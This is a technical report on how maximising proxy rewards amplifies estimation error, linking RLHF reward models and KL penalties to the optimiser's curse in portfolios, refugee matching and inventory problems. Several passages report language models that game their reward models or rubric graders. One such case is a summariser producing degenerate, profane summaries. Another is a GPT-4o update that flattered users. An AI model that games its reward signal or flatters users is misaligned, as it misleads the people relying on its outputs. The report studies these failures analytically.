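# Overoptimisation of proxy rewards and the amplification of estimation error in learned systems

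## Proxy rewards and the two ways of training on them

Many systems choose what to do by maximising an estimate of what people want, because nobody can measure what people want directly, either cheaply or often enough. If the estimate contains errors, maximising it too hard can make the results worse while the estimated score keeps rising. Machine learning researchers call this overoptimisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, encountered it at OpenAI with a language model that summarised Reddit posts. They trained a scoring model to predict which of two summaries a human reader would prefer, then trained the summariser to score well. To test the effect of optimisation, they trained several summarisers to different degrees against an early version of the scoring model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries.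 Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended in swearing. Summaries of quite different posts followed much the same template and contained the same misspellings.

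Newer training methods show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose almost to the end of training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate checker, the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The divergence is common but does not always occur. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports divergence under graders biased towards certain wording or self-praise, and no divergence in two other settings.

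Operations researchers know a related problem from older systems that forecast unknown quantities and then use an optimiser to choose an option based on the forecasts. The optimiser tends to pick options whose value the forecast overstated (the optimiser's curse), so modest forecasting errors can lead to a large error in the estimated value of the chosen option. One natural remedy is to drop the separate forecast and train a single model on the results of its own decisions. Does such end-to-end training avoid amplifying errors, or does the trouble with the summaries show the same amplification inside a trained network?

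### Two meanings of "amplified error"

The *true reward* $R(x,y)$ is the value of output $y$ in situation $x$ by the standard that matters. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the whole response. The *proxy reward* $\hat R(x,y)$ is the estimate or stand-in that a system maximises. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible output a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before optimisation, typically a model already trained to imitate good examples.

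In practice, proxies come in layers. Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgement of summary quality as the true standard, used hired labellers as a proxy for that judgement, and trained a model as a proxy for the labellers. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so even the researchers' own judgements were noisy.

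When a system picks the output $\hat y$ with the highest proxy reward, errors in the proxy can do two kinds of harm. The *optimism gap*, $\hat R(x,\hat y)-R(x,\hat y)$, is the chosen output's estimated reward minus its true reward. *Regret*, $\max_y R(x,y)-R(x,\hat y)$, is the true reward of the best available output minus that of the chosen one.

- Optimism gap without regret: the estimates are 15 minutes for A and 13 for B, so the driver takes A.
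  The estimate promised 15 and the route delivers 10, a gap of 5, but no better route existed and regret is 0.
- Regret without an optimism gap: the estimates are 7 minutes for A and 8 for B, so the driver takes B.
  The estimate promised 8 and the route delivers 8, a gap of 0, but A would have saved 2 minutes more.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but they still rank outputs correctly, so picking the top-scoring output from larger and larger samples cannot steadily lower the true reward.

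An optimism gap can still do damage where people use the promised value to decide whether to adopt a system at all. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities and built the simulation so that no assignment policy could beat random placement. A standard method, which learns a model of employment outcomes and uses it both to choose placements and to evaluate them, reported gains of around 60%. The true gain was zero. Since nothing better than random placement existed, the refugees in the simulation lost nothing in expected employment; whoever relied on the 60% would have been badly misled. (Real refugee matching may well work. After seeing the critique, one of the teams that had published such gains produced new estimates that do not depend on an outcome model.)

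Overoptimisation involves regret because true reward falls. The medical experiment contains both harms, regret and a widening optimism gap. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models grade the answers on the same criteria and the same scale from 0 to 1. Under the weak checker, the panel's score levelled off while the checker's score kept rising, so the optimism gap widened if the panel is roughly right. The fall on HealthBench is evidence of growing regret, since the model from step 200 had done better.

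### A forecast that feeds an optimiser, and a model trained on its decisions

Route planning shows how the two designs differ. In forecast-then-optimise, an analyst collects records of past conditions $x$, such as weather and time of day, and the travel times $c$ on each stretch of road. The analyst fits a model $h$ that predicts $c$ from $x$, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual times. On a new day, the model outputs a forecast $\hat c=h(x)$, and a solver returns the route $w^*(\hat c)$ with the shortest total predicted time. The analyst fits the model without considering how the solver will use the forecast.

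That indifference can be costly. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, considers two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with conditions $x$ on a scale from 0 to 8. Only one fact about the variable route matters, namely where its expected cost crosses 1, and in the example that happens near $x=1$. A least-squares line fits the cost data well overall but puts the crossing at 4, and so sends drivers the wrong way whenever $x$ lies between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data worse, puts the crossing in the right place, and yields nearly optimal choices. Liu scores a forecast by its *decision loss*,

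$$c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c),$$

the actual time on the chosen route minus the actual time on the best one. This is regret with a demanding benchmark, the best route in hindsight; even a forecaster who knew every average travel time would incur some of it on unlucky days.

End-to-end training trains a model directly on the quality of its decisions. For each past day, the model takes in the conditions and outputs a route, and the training program calculates how long that route would have taken at that day's recorded travel times. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total travel time. Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization*, call a model end-to-end if its training minimises the loss from the task itself. Elsewhere in deep learning, the phrase often means only that a network takes raw input such as images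 or audio, without hand-made features. The network may output a decision directly, or it may contain a forecast and a solver as internal layers. In the second design, training adjusts the forecast to improve the resulting decision rather than the forecast's accuracy. With routes, a small change in a parameter usually leaves the chosen route the same but occasionally switches it abruptly, so gradients give little information about how to improve the parameters. Researchers therefore often train on a smoother substitute for the decision loss.

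Terminology varies considerably between papers. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), following a survey by Sadana and colleagues, calls forecast-then-optimise "sequential learning and optimization". It distinguishes this from "integrated learning and optimization", which trains the predictor for decision quality, and "decision rule optimization", which fits a rule that maps conditions to decisions. This report counts the last two as end-to-end training.

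In routing, the records contain real travel times, even for roads that were on nobody's chosen route, so the training program can compute the true travel time of any route the model proposes. These data are finite and noisy, but they measure the true reward. A developer who wants a helpful answer or a faithful summary has no such record for each new text a model writes. The developer has to estimate the score instead, so a model trained on the "outcome" of its outputs is trained on an estimate.

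### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For language models, that estimate usually comes from human comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better response in each pair. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". People find choosing between two responses much easier than writing an ideal answer or giving a consistent mark out of ten.

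To turn choices into scores, developers assume a formula for how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response has a hidden score $r$ and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The formula is a convenient assumption. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences, when real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

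The *reward model* $\hat r(x,y)$ is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. Stiennon and colleagues published a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

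The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and comparisons cannot determine their absolute level. Stiennon and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. An optimism gap in such a system therefore has to be calculated from improvements over some baseline. It is the improvement in the reward model's scores for the new outputs minus their actual improvement, with both on the same scale.

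The reward model then becomes the proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the two usual ways to optimise against it. In *best-of-n*, the developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In each of many rounds of reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

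Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the structure of forecast-then-optimise, and Liu and colleagues call it "two-stage RLHF". Developers first fit a reward model for accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, then search for outputs that the reward model rates highly. They carry out this search by training a neural network on the scores of its own outputs, which makes the procedure look like end-to-end training.

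| System | What the data fit | What produces the decision | Yardstick for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-then-optimise | a forecast of travel times | a solver | forecast times |
| End-to-end training on recorded outcomes | the decision model | the trained model | recorded times |
| RLHF | a reward model | best-of-n, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning | the reward model's scores |

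Direct preference training skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons, which makes its place in this scheme less obvious.

Commercial systems combine several proxies, and the combination can also fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But it also flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

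In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes such failures from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets high proxy rewards even on fresh prompts, but those rewards no longer reflect what users want. Lambert calls this a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem. That description fits the policy but not the reward model, which learned from a limited set of ordinary responses and failed to generalise when it gave the gymnastics summary a high score.

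### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers commonly respond by making the policy pay for moving away from where it started. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which for a given prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that always gives the same response, one the reference policy gave with probability 1%, has a divergence of $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats. The gymnastics summary came from a policy with a divergence of about 250 nats, which is more than five nats per token for summaries meant to stay under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

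The *KL-penalised objective* subtracts this distance from the expected proxy reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how much is deducted from the reward per nat of KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

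If the policy can be any probability distribution at all, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Rafailov and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this result by substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only for identical distributions (Gibbs' inequality), so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

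The new policy is thus the reference policy with each output reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the output's score. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an ordinary one with 99% probability under the reference policy and an odd one with 1%, and the reward model scores the odd one 5 points higher. The odd response's probability rises to about 11% with $\beta=2$, 60% with $\beta=1$, and 99.6% with $\beta=0.5$.

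The same formula shows which errors in the score are harmful. If the score is true reward plus error, $\hat r=R+\varepsilon$, the weight on each output becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels in $Z(x)$ and does not change the policy. An error that favours one response over another by $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, so the same error has a larger effect when the penalty is lighter. The calculation is the same whether a solver, a sampling procedure or a neural network does the maximising.

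## Why choosing the highest estimate magnifies error

A proxy reward can be right on average and still mislead whoever maximises it. Suppose an analyst makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options, meaning that each estimate would average out at the true value over many repetitions. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. An option can come top because it is good or because its error happened to be positive, and usually both contribute. Selecting the highest estimate therefore makes the chosen option's estimate too high on average.

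James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder for an oil field, for example, tends to be the company that most overestimated the amount of oil. Many researchers now use the two names interchangeably.

### Three options worth nothing

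In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is 0 plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. Regret is 0 because no other option was better, and the optimism gap is the full 0.85.

The gap grows with the number of options $n$, to about 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large $n$ it grows roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This growth is slow, so cutting a list from 100 options to 10 removes only about two fifths of the gap. Halving $\sigma$ removes half of it.

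The gap shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are 1 apart, which is as far as noise typically moves an estimate, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the gap averages 0.54. When they are 3 apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the gap averages 0.07. The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

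An identity from Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, helps to make sense of the two numbers. Write $R_i$ for the true reward of option $i$, $\hat R_i$ for its estimate, $\hat k$ for the option with the highest estimate and $k^*$ for the one that is really best. Then

$$\underbrace{\hat R_{\hat k}-R_{\hat k}}_{\text{optimism gap}}=\big(\hat R_{\hat k}-R_{k^*}\big)+\underbrace{\big(R_{k^*}-R_{\hat k}\big)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

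When the true values are 1 apart, the first bracket averages about 0.22, which is the number first printed, and regret makes up the remaining 0.32 of the average optimism gap. If the estimates are unbiased, the first bracket cannot average below zero, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, which averages $R_{k^*}$. The average optimism gap is therefore at least as large as the average regret.

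### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy Smith and Winkler proposed is to discount high estimates before comparing them. This takes an assumption about what options of the kind are usually worth. Say that true rewards are normally distributed around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that the noise in estimate $i$ is normal with variance $\sigma_i^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $R_i$, given its estimate, is proportional to

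$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat R_i-R_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}-\frac{(R_i-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $R_i$, so this is again a normal distribution, with its mean at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $(\hat R_i-R_i)/\sigma_i^2=(R_i-m)/\tau^2$, and solving for $R_i$ gives the shrinkage formula:

$$\mathbb E[R_i\mid \hat R_i]=m+\alpha_i(\hat R_i-m),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

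An exact measurement has $\alpha_i=1$ and keeps its value, while a very noisy one has $\alpha_i$ near 0 and moves almost all the way to the average. If $m=0$ and both variances are 1, then $\alpha_i=1/2$ and the averages are as follows.

| Number of options | Winner's estimate | Winner's true reward | Best true reward available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
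| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner among 100 options promises 3.55 and delivers 1.77. That is far better than the 0 a random pick would deliver, and the winner's true reward keeps rising as the list gets longer. Best-of-n has the same structure, with responses as the options. Noise of this well-behaved kind would therefore make a reward model's scores too rosy and slow the real gains, but it would not have made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries worse. (Researchers also use the shrinkage factor to predict true reward under heavier optimisation.)

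An analyst who reports the shrunken value of 1.77 is right on average, even after choosing the option with the highest estimate. The shrunken value is the average true reward given the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so choosing adds no bias.

All this depends on knowing $m$ and $\tau$. Berman and colleagues test a version that estimates both from the options themselves. They point out that the estimate of $\tau$ is very noisy when there are few options, and that the formula undervalues an option that really is far better than the rest.

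### Unequal noise spoils the choice

When every estimate is equally noisy, $\alpha_i$ is the same for all of them, and shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing their order. An analyst who doesn't correct for the curse therefore overestimates the value of their choice but picks the same option as one who does. The choice may still turn out wrong, but no other rule would do better on average with the same information. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman takes the view that the decisions are fine but the estimate of their value is too high.

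When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and the analyst can measure it exactly, while ten others are worth 0 and have estimates with noise of standard deviation 1. The analyst chooses the best option only if all ten noisy estimates fall below 0.5. Each does so with probability 0.691, and all ten do with probability $0.691^{10}\approx 0.025$. The analyst therefore chooses an option worth 0 about 97.5% of the time, while expecting a value of about 1.5 on average. The average regret is almost 0.5.

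Shrinkage can correct this error if the analyst has a fair idea of how much options usually differ. With $m=0$ and $\tau=0.5$, each noisy estimate keeps a fifth of its value and has to exceed 2.5 to beat the good option, which loses only about 6% of the time. With $\tau=1$, which reflects a vaguer belief that some options might be very good, noisy estimates keep half their value and the good option still loses 82% of the time.

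The example is relevant to proxy rewards because a learned estimate is usually most accurate for options that resemble its training data and least accurate for unfamiliar ones. A search for the highest estimate therefore tends to favour unfamiliar options.

### Error maximisation in portfolios

Portfolio selection is an early example of the problem. In the model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor divides money among assets to get the highest expected return for a given amount of risk, measured by the variance of the return. The investor must estimate each asset's expected return and variance, and the correlations between assets. *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (Michaud, 1989) argued that the method's main problem is that it maximises the effects of errors in these estimates, and that without constraints it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset.

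Broadie's *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* gives an example with five assets whose true expected returns are 0.6%, 1.0%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 2.2% a month. Broadie simulated 24 months of returns and estimated the portfolio inputs from them. By luck, the third asset did very well and its expected return was estimated at 4.2%, so the portfolio with the highest estimated return consisted of that asset alone. Its true expected return was 1.4% when 2.2% was available, giving an optimism gap of 2.8 percentage points and a regret of 0.8. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance was close to the true minimum-variance portfolio, because the variances were much easier to estimate than the expected returns.

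More data reduces the loss only slowly. In Broadie's simulations, the highest-return portfolio typically fell short of the best one by 0.70 points a month with two years of data, 0.46 with ten and 0.21 with fifty. These figures assume that average returns stay fixed, even over fifty years. In *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil (2024) let the averages drift as they had in historical data. With monthly returns, the best portfolios came from using only the last 24 months. With daily returns, portfolios based on a single day could beat those based on 250 days. No window came close to removing the loss. At one level of risk, an investor who knew the true expected returns would have earned about 2% a month instead of about 1.3%.

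The name "error maximisation" is disputed. Mark Kritzman called it hype in 2006 and offered two examples, one with eight country indices whose expected returns were almost identical and one with four very different indices. Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's paper, reran both using inputs estimated from simulated five-year samples. For the eight countries, at a moderate level of risk aversion, the ideal portfolio had a utility (return less a charge for risk) of 3.3, equal weights scored 3.0, and the optimised portfolios averaged 1.3. In the four-index example, the optimised portfolios did about as well as equal weights. Michaud heads an investment firm and recommends his own refinement of the method, so he has a stake in the dispute. Still, his result for the eight countries is a serious problem for Kritzman's case, because optimising on estimates did much worse than equal weighting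 even where confusing near-identical assets might seem harmless.

### Fitted models that grade their own choices

A policy that places refugees or sets prices makes a separate choice for each case. Suppose each of several thousand people could go to either of two cities that are equally good for that person, and every estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The higher of each person's two estimates is too high by 0.56 on average. Averaging over thousands of people removes the random error but not this bias, so the policy's estimated gain looks both large and precise.

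Analysts often report such gains without an independent check. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in ten years of *Management Science* that fit a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a fitted model's predictions of what would have happened, and in 35 of those the same model had guided the optimisation. Twenty-five papers cited the model's predictive accuracy to support their results.

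The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues, which produced spurious gains of about 60%, shows that that defence is weak. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the city, so no kind of person was especially suited to a particular city. Because every city was full, sending one person to a better city meant sending another to a worse one, and total expected employment stayed the same. Models trained on 33,000 past placements still picked up apparent matches between kinds of people and particular cities, and the solver used these to place 1,000 new arrivals among 43 cities. All three types of model tested led to estimated gains, and the largest came from gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and had been used in earlier refugee research. Evaluating the placements with models retrained on resampled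 data reduced the false gains for two types of model but not for the third, a penalised logistic regression.

### Splitting the data

The obvious precaution is to choose an option with one part of the data and evaluate it with another. The luck that made the option win in the first part will recur in the second only by chance. End-to-end training also needs fresh records, because it keeps the parameters that did best on the old ones.

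In a simple comparison of two versions of a web page, splitting the data removes the optimism gap but makes the choice worse. If the true averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations and each version gets 50 visitors, an analyst who uses all the data picks the worse version 16% of the time, and one who chooses on half the data does so 24% of the time, according to a formula from Berman and colleagues. Other corrections, such as estimating the gap by resampling and subtracting it, change only the reported number. Berman and colleagues compared nine methods and found that none was best in every case. When the versions were tied, *cross-fitting*, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, was best at removing the bias in the winner's estimate, but shrinkage or resampling did better on mean squared error, which counts noise as well as bias. When one version was clearly better, leaving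 the estimate uncorrected did best. No method had lower regret than choosing the version with the highest average on all the data.

Splitting fails for a fitted model whose errors are bias, because models fitted to the two halves then make the same errors. Write $\hat Q(x,t)$ for the evaluation model's prediction when a person with characteristics $x$ gets treatment $t$, and $Q(x,t)$ for the true expected outcome. The optimism gap of a policy $\hat\pi$ is the average over people of

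$$\sum_t \hat\pi(t\mid x)\,\big[\hat Q(x,t)-Q(x,t)\big].$$

The bracketed term averages out if it is independent noise with mean zero, but not if the policy favours treatments for which the term is positive in every sample. Bastani and colleagues construct an example of the second case for each of two common sources of bias.

A misspecified model can cause this error even with unlimited data. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose, from 0 to a peak of 10 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin, which explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. The analyst then chooses the dose with the highest predicted benefit. This is a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 9.95 but the actual benefit is 0. Fitting the line to a second sample gives the same prediction, so it does not reveal the error.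 The model is badly wrong only in a tiny range of doses, which hardly affects its overall accuracy, but choosing the highest prediction selects a dose in that range.

The other source is *regularisation*, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps a model from fitting noise. It can do harm even in a well-specified model. Suppose a person's outcome is $bx$ in both city A and city B, where $x$ is some personal characteristic and $b$ is positive, and almost everyone in the records went to B. The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for $x$ in city B only. The data are enough to estimate the sum of the two, $b$, but give little information about how to divide it, so the penalty splits it evenly. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ for B but predicts $bx/2$ for A. When $x$ is negative, the prediction for A is higher, so the policy sends all such people there. The predicted average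 gain is about $0.2b$, though the city makes no difference. A model fitted to fresh data of the same kind has the same error. The error would fade with enough placements in A, but a model can look accurate and stable long before then.

Regularisation here pulls a prediction towards zero, much as shrinkage does, but it creates an optimism gap, whereas shrinkage removes one. Shrinkage pulls each option's estimated value towards the average in proportion to its noise. Regularisation penalises the model's coefficients instead, which can raise an option's estimate.

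### Evaluation without a model

If chance decided who got which treatment in the past, an analyst can evaluate a new policy with no model at all. *Inverse probability weighting* keeps only the people whose past treatment happens to be the one the new policy would choose, and gives more weight to those for whom that treatment was unlikely. For person $i$, let $A_i$ be the city they went to, $g_i$ the city the policy would choose, $Y_i$ whether they found work, and $p_i$ the probability with which chance sent them to $A_i$. The estimate of the policy's employment rate is

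$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_{i:\,A_i=g_i} Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i:\,A_i=g_i} 1/p_i}.$$

Every $Y_i$ is a real outcome, so a model's errors cannot affect the estimate, provided the analyst did not use these outcomes to choose the policy. The estimate is noisy, though, because with dozens of cities, few refugees happen to have gone where the policy would send them. A variant, augmented weighting, starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors observed in the matching cases. It is usually less noisy, and if the probabilities are known, it stays valid even when the model is bad.

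Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded to the critique in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by applying these methods to real American placements. In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the fitted model predicted that matching would raise this by 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and the weighting gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The purely model-free interval included zero in four of ten combinations of data and method. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse had not inflated their original results, and suggest that regularisation may have made their models understate the differences between cities. The estimates make it likely that matching helps, but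 the size of the gain is much less certain, since the first interval includes both almost no gain and more than twice the gain the model predicted.

An analyst can also take the later test into account when choosing the policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) computes the policies that best trade off the expected improvement against the ratio of that improvement to its standard error under inverse probability weighting. The higher this ratio, the more likely the policy is to pass a significance test on held-out data. A policy that departs sharply from past practice matches few records, so its improvement is hard to confirm. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the historical one and shifts each person's treatment probabilities only part of the way towards what the model recommends, moving further where the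 predicted benefit is large and the outcomes vary little. Among the best trade-off policies, those with a higher expected improvement than this one are less likely to pass. The KL penalty also keeps a policy near its starting point, but it depends only on distance, whereas this method accounts for the uncertainty that distance creates. The analyst still relies on a fitted model to propose the policy, so a poor model can waste the effort, but the analyst uses the held-out outcomes to decide whether to adopt it.

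## When end-to-end training beats forecasting first, and when it loses

A model can fit the data well and still lead to a bad decision, like the straight line that led to a useless dose of a drug. End-to-end training fits a model for the quality of its decisions, but it often leads to worse decisions than forecasting first. When the family of models is well-specified, fitting for accuracy uses the same data more efficiently, so forecasting first has lower regret. When the family is misspecified, end-to-end training usually does better once there is enough data to outweigh its extra noise.

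### Three procedures

Let $z$ be something the analyst does not know when choosing a decision $w$, such as tomorrow's demand, and let $c(w,z)$ be the known cost of $w$ for each value of $z$. The analyst wants a low expected cost $v(w)=\mathbb E[c(w,z)]$ but has only $n$ past observations $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Regret is now a difference in expected cost rather than reward.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of getting from data to a decision. Two of them use a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. The decision $w_\theta$ is the one that would have the lowest expected cost if $P_\theta$ were true.

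- *Estimate-then-optimise* is forecast-then-optimise with a whole distribution as the forecast. The analyst picks $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which means taking the value that makes the recorded data most probable, $\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_i\log p_\theta(z_i)$, and then takes the decision $w_{\hat\theta}$.
- *Integrated estimation and optimisation* is end-to-end training with a forecast inside. The analyst picks the $\theta$ whose decision would have cost least in the past, $\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_i c(w_\theta,z_i)$, and takes $w_{\hat\theta}$.
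- *Sample average approximation* has no model of $z$ at all. The analyst takes whichever decision would have cost least in the past, $\hat w=\arg\min_w\frac1n\sum_i c(w,z_i)$.

### A shop that stocks for nine days in ten

A shop orders perishable goods each morning before it knows the day's demand. An unsold unit costs it 1 and a missed sale costs it 9. Another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 10%, so the best order is the 90% quantile of demand, the amount that covers demand on nine days out of ten. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem.

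Suppose the analyst assumes that demand is exponentially distributed with an unknown mean $m$, so small demands are common and large ones increasingly rare. The 90% quantile of that distribution is $m\ln 10\approx 2.30m$, so estimate-then-optimise sets the order at 2.30 times average past demand. If the assumption is right, the average of $n$ days has variance $m^2/n$, and the order has variance $2.30^2m^2/n\approx5.3m^2/n$.

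The integrated procedure uses the same formula but chooses $m$ to minimise past costs. Every order quantity corresponds to some value of $m$, so the procedure selects the order that would have been cheapest in the past, which is the 90% quantile of the recorded demands. Sample average approximation gives the same answer. In large samples, the variance of this quantile is $0.9\times0.1/(nf^2)$, where $f$ is the probability density of demand at the quantile. For the exponential distribution, $f=0.1/m$, so the variance is $9m^2/n$.

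The end-to-end rule is noisier because it uses less of the data. It depends on how many past demands exceeded a given order, but not on how far they exceeded it, while the average uses the size of every demand. According to Liu, decision-focused training has this weakness in general, because turning forecasts into decisions and then into costs filters out much of the information in the data.

The comparison changes if demand is actually uniform between 0 and 2, with every amount equally likely. Because the mean is 1, the fitted-mean rule still orders 2.30 in the limit, which is more than the shop could ever sell. The end-to-end rule approaches the correct order of 1.80.

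| True demand | Rule | Order with unlimited data | Average regret after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | fitted mean | 2.30 | 0.026 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | end-to-end | 2.30 | 0.045 |
| Uniform, 0 to 2 | fitted mean | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| Uniform, 0 to 2 | end-to-end | 1.80 | 0.009 |

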